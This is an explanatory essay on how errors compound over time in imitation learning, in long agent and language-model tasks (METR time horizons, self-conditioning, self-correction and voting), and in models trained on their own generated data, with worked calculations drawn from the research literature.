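Suppose each step multiplies the car's existing deviation from its course by a factor g, and the learner's steering adds another 1 millimetre. If g = 0.9, the deviation levels off at 1 centimetre. After 100 steps, it reaches 10 centimetres if g = 1 and 2.6 metres if g = 1.05.

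Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that g can exceed 1 even if the car naturally settles after a disturbance and the expert steers it steadily. They constructed tasks with both properties in which the learner's error while acting grows at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ times its training error, up to a limit. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The result covers any learner that reacts smoothly to its current position and whose random variation, if any, is the same everywhere.

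The learner may be unable to tell from the recordings which correction is needed. In a simplified version of the argument, each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. Subtracting 1.1 times the deviation removes it in the first case but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. No correction in fixed proportion to the deviation works in both cases. The full proof uses two systems that would settle if the learner did nothing. But a smooth learner that copies the expert where there are recordings must also act nearby, and in one of the two systems those actions enlarge the deviation.

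In a simulation of such a system, the learner's prediction errors on the expert's data fell during training, but its performance got worse. Random actions did better than any of the trained learners because the system damped the effects of those actions. A developer who checked only how well the program predicted the expert would have missed the decline in performance.

This exponential growth is also a worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiment had continuous actions too, but its loss did not grow with the length of the task.

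### Recordings that show how to recover

The results differ mainly in whether they rely on small departures from the expert's path staying small. Foster and colleagues avoid this assumption by making departures rare, which requires a learner that can match the expert exactly. A learner that cannot do this needs a way to return to the expert's path, which DAgger provides by collecting the expert's corrections for the learner's mistakes.

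Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain copying can also work if the expert's recordings cover enough positions around the usual path. Their bound then does not grow exponentially, even for systems that do not settle by themselves, as long as the expert's steering keeps them stable. Without such coverage, errors in an unstable system can double at each step, whatever method the learner uses.

Researchers may be able to get this coverage without repeatedly asking the expert about the learner's mistakes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that they can do so by adding random disturbances of a fixed size to the expert's actions during recording. For a car, this would mean jolting the wheel and recording how the driver corrects the course. The corrections still come from outside the learner, but the researchers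 collect them before it drives.

Another remedy is action chunking, in which the learner chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out without adjusting to its position in between. This stops the learner from making a deviation worse by reacting to it wrongly, and it gives a system that settles by itself time to do so. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, learners that chose four or eight actions at a time avoided exponential growth in errors. Simchowitz and colleagues had designed that system to make copying difficult, so the result does not show how much chunking would help a robot in ordinary use.

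## Language models on long tasks: does one mistake lead to more?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything it has already written. A wrong token stays in the text and affects later choices. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that such errors make long outputs hopeless.

Suppose that each token is wrong with probability e, whatever came before it, and that no later token can repair the damage. The chance that n tokens contain no error is then

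(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1 per cent and n = 100, the chance of a correct output is about 37 per cent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also uses this example. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004 per cent. If something corrects 90 per cent of the errors as they happen, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance rises to 90 per cent for 100 tokens and 37 per cent for 1,000. This allows outputs ten times as long at the same reliability, but the chance still falls as outputs get longer.

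Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model with a 1 per cent error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Halving the error rate raises single-step accuracy by only half a percentage point, but doubles the number of steps to 138. Tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

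### Errors that a model can repair

LeCun's argument treats every uncaught error as permanent. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong has a 10 per cent chance of noticing and repairing the damage at each later step. Its chance of being on the right track then settles at the level where errors appear as fast as they disappear:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91 per cent

The table gives the chance that the work is correct after a given number of steps, with an error rate of 1 per cent throughout.

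| Steps | No repair | 90% of errors caught at once, the rest permanent | 10% chance of repair at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 91% |

The two kinds of correction look equally good after 100 steps but differ widely after 1,000. On very long tasks, the most important factor is whether an error can still be repaired. For example, an agent can rewrite a faulty function an hour later, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

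The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster, more outputs are perfect than the formula predicts, as in Foster and colleagues' example of a learner that makes all its mistakes in one drive out of a thousand.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors do cluster because only a few tokens are decisive, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. If the model gets one of these wrong, it tends to continue fluently from the wrong premise. If it gets another token wrong, the result may be a clumsy phrase with no further consequences. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. With k decisive tokens, the chance of a correct output becomes

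(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e₁ is the error rate for decisive tokens and e₂ the much lower rate for the others. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are decisive, e₁ is 1 per cent and e₂ is zero, the chance is 40 per cent instead of 0.004.

If the share of decisive tokens stays the same, this slows the decline but does not stop it. An output of 10,000 tokens would have 900 decisive ones, and the chance of getting them all right would be about 0.01 per cent. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suggest that k grows more slowly than n and may reach a ceiling, since even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. But elsewhere they describe the 9 per cent share they cite as stable, which would make k grow in proportion to n. They acknowledge that k and the two error rates have not yet been measured together on one test. Their argument is a good reason to doubt LeCun's formula, but it does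 not establish what should replace it.

### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how AI agents' success depends on the length of a task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

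In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of success then has a half-life, as vulnerabilities do in Google's model of old code, and this half-life is the agent's 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit between this model and METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

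If the failure rate is constant, the 80 per cent horizon must be a fixed share of the 50 per cent one:

ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The next table compares this with METR's estimates for three Anthropic models.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes | 0.07 |

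Ord had only the first of these and thought 0.25 close enough to what a constant rate predicts, given the noise in the data. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, which already gave some reason for doubt. The later ratios are much too low to fit a constant rate across all tasks.

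The Opus 4.6 estimates date from February 2026 and come from a larger set of tasks than the Opus 4.5 ones. The next month, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Even if Opus 4.6 lost the full 20 per cent and its 80 per cent horizon did not change, the ratio would be only 0.09. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026, when METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models therefore cannot yet provide a good test.

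### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A low ratio does not rule out a constant failure rate within each task. Ord mentions in a footnote that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, and that averaging over them would distort the curve.

Suppose that an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on a quarter of the tasks, 100 minutes on another quarter, 1,000 minutes on the third quarter and 10,000 minutes on the last. It succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take 16 minutes, and most of its failures are in the hardest quarter. At 250 minutes, it has almost no chance on the hardest quarter and an 18 per cent chance on the next, but it usually completes tasks in the other two, so it succeeds on 50 per cent overall. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is 0.07, although the failure rate never changes during any task. The overall success rate falls quickly at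 first and slowly later because most of the early failures are on the hardest tasks. Failures in Adams's IBM data followed the same pattern because the most troublesome faults were removed first.

METR's repeated runs confirm that difficulty varies a great deal among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, GPT-5 should have had the same result all six times on only 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks.

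The shape of the curve matters most when people need high reliability. Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, its 99 per cent horizon would be about four minutes. If it instead followed the kind of curve that METR fits, drawn through both of METR's figures for the model, its 99 per cent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

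Ord also noticed that people's success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12. A constant failure rate would give 0.4 per cent at 12 hours (Ord's figure, 6.25 per cent, is too high). People may be better than models at repairing their mistakes, but a mixture of more and less able people would produce a similar curve.

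### Whether agents fail more often later in a task

Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord dropped the constant-rate model in February 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao proved that METR's curves cannot support that conclusion. Whenever the ratio of the two horizons is below a quarter, a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the failure rate within each task is constant, falling or rising.

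Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate rises during the task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at one hour of the task carry the same risk as one attempt at two hours. Averaged over tasks, the length at which two attempts have a 50 per cent chance of both succeeding should therefore be half the ordinary 50 per cent horizon, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and the horizon for two attempts will be more than half the ordinary one.

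Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. Among the leading models, the horizon for two attempts was typically about 76 per cent of the ordinary horizon in the original data and 70 per cent in the newer data. For all five leading models in the original data, the margin of error excluded a constant or falling rate, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. No model showed clear signs of a falling rate.

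The newer data are less clear. The same comparison pointed to a rising rate in three of the five leading models on which it could be run. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed, it pointed to a rising rate in none of ten models. The results depend on the assumption that a one-hour task is like the first half of a two-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per minute from the start, the comparison would give the same result even if the rate did not rise during a task. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

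*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that agents' failure rate rises as they work, but its numbers are hard to trust. It reports an average reliability of 61 per cent per step and projects 42 per cent success over eight steps. At 61 per cent per step, the success rate over eight steps would be only about 2 per cent (0.61⁸).

### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

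All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half the runs to contain a mistake.

A wrong total makes every later total wrong, even if the model makes no new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. This accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

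Models may do worse as a task goes on because they have more text to read, or because that text contains their own errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they called self-conditioning.

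The researchers changed the history themselves, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect than METR's data. They suggest that training explains the effect, because a language model first learns to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Larger models were more accurate with long histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, so larger size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

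Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier mistakes from leading to more. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out intermediate work first were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. One possible reason is that developers train these models to reach correct answers rather than just predict likely text. Another is that the models' intermediate work did not refer back to their earlier answers, so old mistakes may have had less influence.

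Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, each with at least 80 per cent of its totals correct. If errors are independent and permanent, the GPT-5 result implies about one error in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

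Another remedy was to delete old turns from the text. When Sinha and colleagues gave a model without reasoning only the last few turns, it stayed accurate for longer. Like restarting a Patriot battery, this clears the accumulated errors without fixing their cause. It works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent working on a real project may lose important information if its early turns are deleted.

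It is less clear how often self-conditioning occurs in real work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on agents' failures in three more realistic tests and judged that 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failures looked like self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent might also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the results from planted errors.

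### Checking one's own answers

If models could reliably find their own mistakes, errors would no longer be permanent. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do this by asking them to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The questions were school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

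| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With reviews only of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviews made the answers worse in all four cases. In the last column, the researchers used the known solutions to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, so a review could never make a correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting that self-correction worked had used the solutions in this way.

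Even some of the gains in the last column are weak evidence that a model can correct itself. On the common-sense questions, most of GPT-3.5's gain came from outside information that an answer was wrong. Each question has five options, and a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would have raised the score from 75.8 to about 88 per cent in two further attempts, close to the 89.7 that GPT-3.5 achieved.

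Part of the difficulty is that most first answers may already be right. When GPT-4 gets 95.5 per cent of its first answers right, there are about 21 correct answers for every wrong one. If a review spoils 1 per cent of the correct answers, it must fix more than 21 per cent of the wrong ones to improve accuracy. Software has the same problem because fixes can introduce new faults, so repairing very rare faults can do more harm than good.

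Asking several copies of a model to criticise one another did not help much either. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote, using nine responses for each method. The debate got 83.0 per cent of the mathematics problems right, and the vote got 88.2 per cent.

All these models came out before reasoning models, so the results may not apply to current systems. Sinha and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence about one newer family. Before each new addition, models were told to recheck the previous total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Qwen3 models that already reasoned before answering barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but their accuracy collapsed sooner because the checks filled the limited space they had for text. In these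 tests, working carefully through the next answer helped more than rechecking earlier ones.

Outside checks avoid much of this difficulty, because a failed test shows a model which answer to reconsider. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much more readily than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. The newer agents still struggled on tasks without clear feedback. Tests also reveal only the errors they cover, and even agents with test results often broke working code when maintaining programs over many rounds.

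### Voting on a million steps

A majority vote reduces errors without any new information from outside. Suppose that a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and answers the same question three times independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong, and the chance of that is at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. If a model takes such a vote at every step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37 to 97 per cent.

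A million steps would still contain about 300 errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed with more than five or six disks when they had to list every move.

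Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at the company Cognizant, made a separate request to a model for each move. The model received only the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so its input never included a long history of its own errors. It had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed that answer to the next step.

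If a single answer is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the wrong one gets k votes ahead first is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ)

For small e this is close to eᵏ. The chosen model, GPT-4.1 mini, made an error roughly once in a thousand answers. The table uses a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
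|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without an error. According to the formula, a task a thousand times as long would require a winning lead only one vote larger. Most steps need only the minimum number of votes, so the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

Voting on single steps matters because longer attempts are less likely to be completely correct. At the same error rate, only 37 per cent of attempts at 1,000 moves in a row would be completely correct, and only 0.005 per cent of attempts at 10,000 moves. The system would have to make an enormous number of attempts before enough of them agreed. For the same reason, voting on complete programs is much less effective than voting on each small part.

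These calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of its errors come from questions it always gets wrong in the same way. Three votes then reduce the error rate to 0.12 per cent instead of 0.03, and no number of votes can bring it below 0.1 per cent. Voting would not help on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. It also improved results only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running totals.

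Meyerson and colleagues found that some errors were shared between votes. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers and tried to repair the format. They found that the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers, so they discarded them and requested new ones, which removed some of the shared errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of votes.

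Before the main run, the researchers tested the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most errors recur on the same steps, but if one in ten did, the test could easily have missed them.

The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. People gave the model a correct strategy, each position has one right next move under that strategy, and answers can be compared for an exact match. Meyerson and colleagues regard finding the steps and the strategy as a separate problem, with only preliminary results so far. By contrast, METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Nobody can list the steps of such a task in advance, and an agent may have to remember what it has already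 tried, including what went wrong.

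## Generative models trained on their own output

A language model may make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in its context, but the effect normally ends with the task. It can last longer if developers train the next model on the first one's output. The second model then learns the first one's mistakes and adds its own to the data used to train a third, so time in this process is measured in training generations.

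*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the decline in models trained on generated output. Early on, models lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output barely resembles that data and usually varies much less. The paper gives three causes. Each generation learns from a finite sample, which may not contain the rare cases, and this alone is enough to cause collapse. The model may also be too simple for the data, as when one bell curve has to represent two, and the training method may favour some solutions over others.

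### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

Take n numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Estimate the curve's average and variance (the square of the standard deviation) from these numbers. Then discard them, draw n new ones from a bell curve with the estimated values, and repeat.

The usual formula for the variance is right on average, so one might expect the errors to cancel out. They don't, because they multiply. A variance that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its original value. On average, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per generation, so after t generations the standard deviation is typically

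e^(−t/(2(n − 1)))

The table uses n = 100 and ignores any shift in the average.

| Generation | Typical standard deviation | Values more than 1 from the average | Values more than 3 from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 32% | 1 in 370 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 27% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 20% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 10% | 1 in 1.5 million |

After 20 generations, the curve still looks much the same in the middle, but it has lost two thirds of its most extreme values.

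Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 and that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this distance grows because each new sample shifts the average a little at random, not because the variance shrinks.

Even that growth comes from a few rare sequences in which the variance becomes very large. In a typical sequence, the variance shrinks until the mean stops moving. With large samples, the mean stops within one original standard deviation of its starting point more than half the time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by what almost always happens in one sequence, because developers train a single sequence of models and never see the average over many.

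Larger samples slow the loss of spread proportionally. With n samples per generation, the spread halves in about 1.4n generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) likewise finds that the spread nears zero only after roughly n generations.

### How long a rare fact survives

A simple model for text starts with a collection of n separate items. Each generation draws n items at random from the previous collection, with repeats allowed. An item that appears once in a large collection has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next one, after which it can never return. Eventually the collection consists of copies of a single item.

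Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to n, the number of items in each generation, times the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. They conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing any collapse. Their estimate is too high for very varied data, because each item is a copy of one in the previous generation, and after about 2n generations all the items descend from a single original, however varied the data were. With trillions of items, total collapse would still take trillions of generations.

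Rare facts disappear much sooner. In the same model, a fact that appears ten times has a 50% chance of disappearing within about 27 generations, whether the collection has a million items or a trillion. For a fact that appears 1,000 times, the chance reaches 50% after about 2,900 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* similarly finds that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Real language models do more than copy, so they may sometimes reconstruct a lost fact from related ones, or lose one that was still in the data.

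### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. Training on a set of Wikipedia articles reduced the perplexity from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each passage of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64. They trained the next generation on this output, which was the same size as the original data set.

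In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on no original data, and Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. In the other, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. They graph the error for each generation but don't list the values. Schaeffer and colleagues, describing the graph in a 2023 version of the paper, say perplexity rises, then falls, then levels off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. That would put it at 38 to 51, somewhat lower than an increase of 20 to 28 points implies. By either account, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m did before it was trained on any.

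The later models' writing got much worse, though. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture but contradicted itself about dates. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more passages that the first model would have been likely to write, but also some that it would almost never have written. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse and doubled their perplexity.

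The text generation method may have exaggerated the effect. Shumailov and colleagues searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. This search leaves out rare wordings even when the data set is unlimited, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of finite samples.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it. They worked out the answer for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each batch has T examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects each answer. After training on one batch of real data, the expected squared error is

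E₁ = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

*Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each batch replaces the last. Every generation adds another E₁, so the error after n generations is nE₁. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the training set. Its noise moves the model 1/n as far, which adds only 1/n² as much squared error. The total is

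E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which always stays below E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64E₁.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but generating n times as much new data for the nth generation. The error then grows with the logarithm of n. The next table gives the error in multiples of E₁. Its last column shows the approximate error if all the accumulated data were real, for T much larger than d.

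| Generation | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated | Accumulated, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Accumulating data stops the error from growing, but a training set a thousand times larger does not improve the model. By the same algebra, the error stays below 2E₁ however fast the amount of generated data grows.

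For their main experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss (the natural logarithm of the perplexity) on held-out stories.

| Model | 1st generation | 4th, accumulated | 4th, replaced, growing size | 4th, replaced | 10th, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
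| The same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

In the first row, replacing the data raised the perplexity from about 6 to 18 over ten generations. The increase was far larger when the model strongly favoured likely words, which supports the suspicion that the search method Shumailov and colleagues used made collapse worse.

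The loss fell slightly when generated stories were added to the original ones. Later models also trained for longer, so the generated stories were probably not the main reason. The first model trained on a fifth of the original stories had a loss of 2.56 after one pass through the data. Adding three generated sets reduced it to 2.28, but training on the same original stories three times reduced it to 1.99. The original stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment used no human text.

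The results for images were less favourable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data, a model that generated faces eventually produced nearly the same face every time. When they accumulated the data, its error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces. They also cite an earlier experiment in which another image model deteriorated quickly despite accumulation, apparently when each generation added twice as much data as already existed. The linear calculation doesn't predict this, perhaps because it accounts only for random noise, not for the errors of a model that cannot represent its data.

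Developers with a fixed computing budget cannot keep training on all the data as it grows. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a sample of constant size. They report that the models deteriorated slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Collapse or Thrive*, write that the loss appears to stabilise.

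### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, looked at whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows, if a fixed share p of that set is synthetic. They assumed that the synthetic data follow a slightly different rule from the real data, and called the average squared difference between the two rules' answers c². For linear regression with n examples in total, the error is then approximately

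σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduce the first term, which comes from noise, but not the second, which comes from the synthetic data. With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a synthetic share of 10 per cent adds 0.01 to the error, the same amount that noise adds at 10,000 examples. Beyond that point, further data help less and less. With a synthetic share of 1 per cent, the two terms are equal at a million examples.

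Dohmatob and colleagues warn that as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can cause collapse. This warning therefore applies to very large training sets. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of 0.1 per cent from the same work. The formula contains no threshold, and with a 0.1 per cent share its terms would be equal at 100 million examples.

This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' upper limit. When generated data accumulate without new real data, p approaches 1 and c² is about the first model's error, E₁. The formula then gives a permanent error of about E₁, close to the 1.64E₁ of the exact calculation.

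Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the permanent error unless their weight falls towards zero. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also links collapse to a change in how performance improves with more data. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it found that enough real data can overcome the problem, but no amount of purely synthetic data can restore the original rate of improvement.

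In Dohmatob and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, improvement slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share rose. Their language models, trained on children's stories, improved more slowly when part of the data was synthetic, and the researchers predicted that this improvement would eventually stop too. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones below 10 billion tokens but worse above 30 billion, so increasing model size was not a reliable remedy.

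### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulating data avoids collapse, by which they mean an error that keeps growing with each generation. Dohmatob and colleagues say that mixing in real data does not avoid collapse, but they use the word for an error that more data cannot remove.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Three of them define it as error that rises sharply, rises at all, or grows without limit. The other five say a model has collapsed when additional data help less, when all variety disappears, when rare cases disappear, when whole categories vanish or blur together, or when it produces things the real data would never contain. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, on which the error of a face generator doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. The group that ran the experiment saw collapse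 because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that synthetic data are unlikely to make future models useless, but they expect models to lose some rare cases. Their forecast depends on which assumptions they consider realistic, and Schaeffer had co-written the main paper in favour of accumulation. Distinguishing useless models from models that lose rare cases is still useful, because a low average error can hide a large loss of rare cases, as with the faces without glasses.

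### Checking generated data before training

Developers seldom train on everything a model produces. They may discard text that fails a test, or ask people or another model to choose the best examples. This selection can provide outside correction even if developers add no new human data to the training set.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a checker that rejects generated examples too far from its own estimate of the right answer. This reduces random error but pulls the model towards the checker's estimate, which may be wrong. In linear regression, the distance between the model's estimate and the checker's shrinks by a constant factor each generation, apart from sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

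Suppose the right answer is 0, the checker's estimate is 1, and the first model's estimate is −2. If the distance between the model's estimate and the checker's shrinks by a fifth each generation, the model's estimate is almost exactly 0 after five generations, 0.68 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. Someone who stopped after five generations would think the method worked perfectly. Yi and colleagues found that a stricter checker makes the model converge faster, but to the same value.

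They then trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a checker kept the most realistic tenth of the generated images for the next round. The best result was 21.2 on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without a checker, the images degraded badly. But the best checker had been trained on the 60,000 real digits, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. Checkers trained on fewer real images helped less, and some made the generator worse.

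In a test on news summaries, the checker compared a language model's summaries with human-written ones and kept the best eighth. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, its score fluctuated around the starting value for 15 rounds but did not collapse. This is some evidence that collapse in language models depends on the task and on how they generate text.
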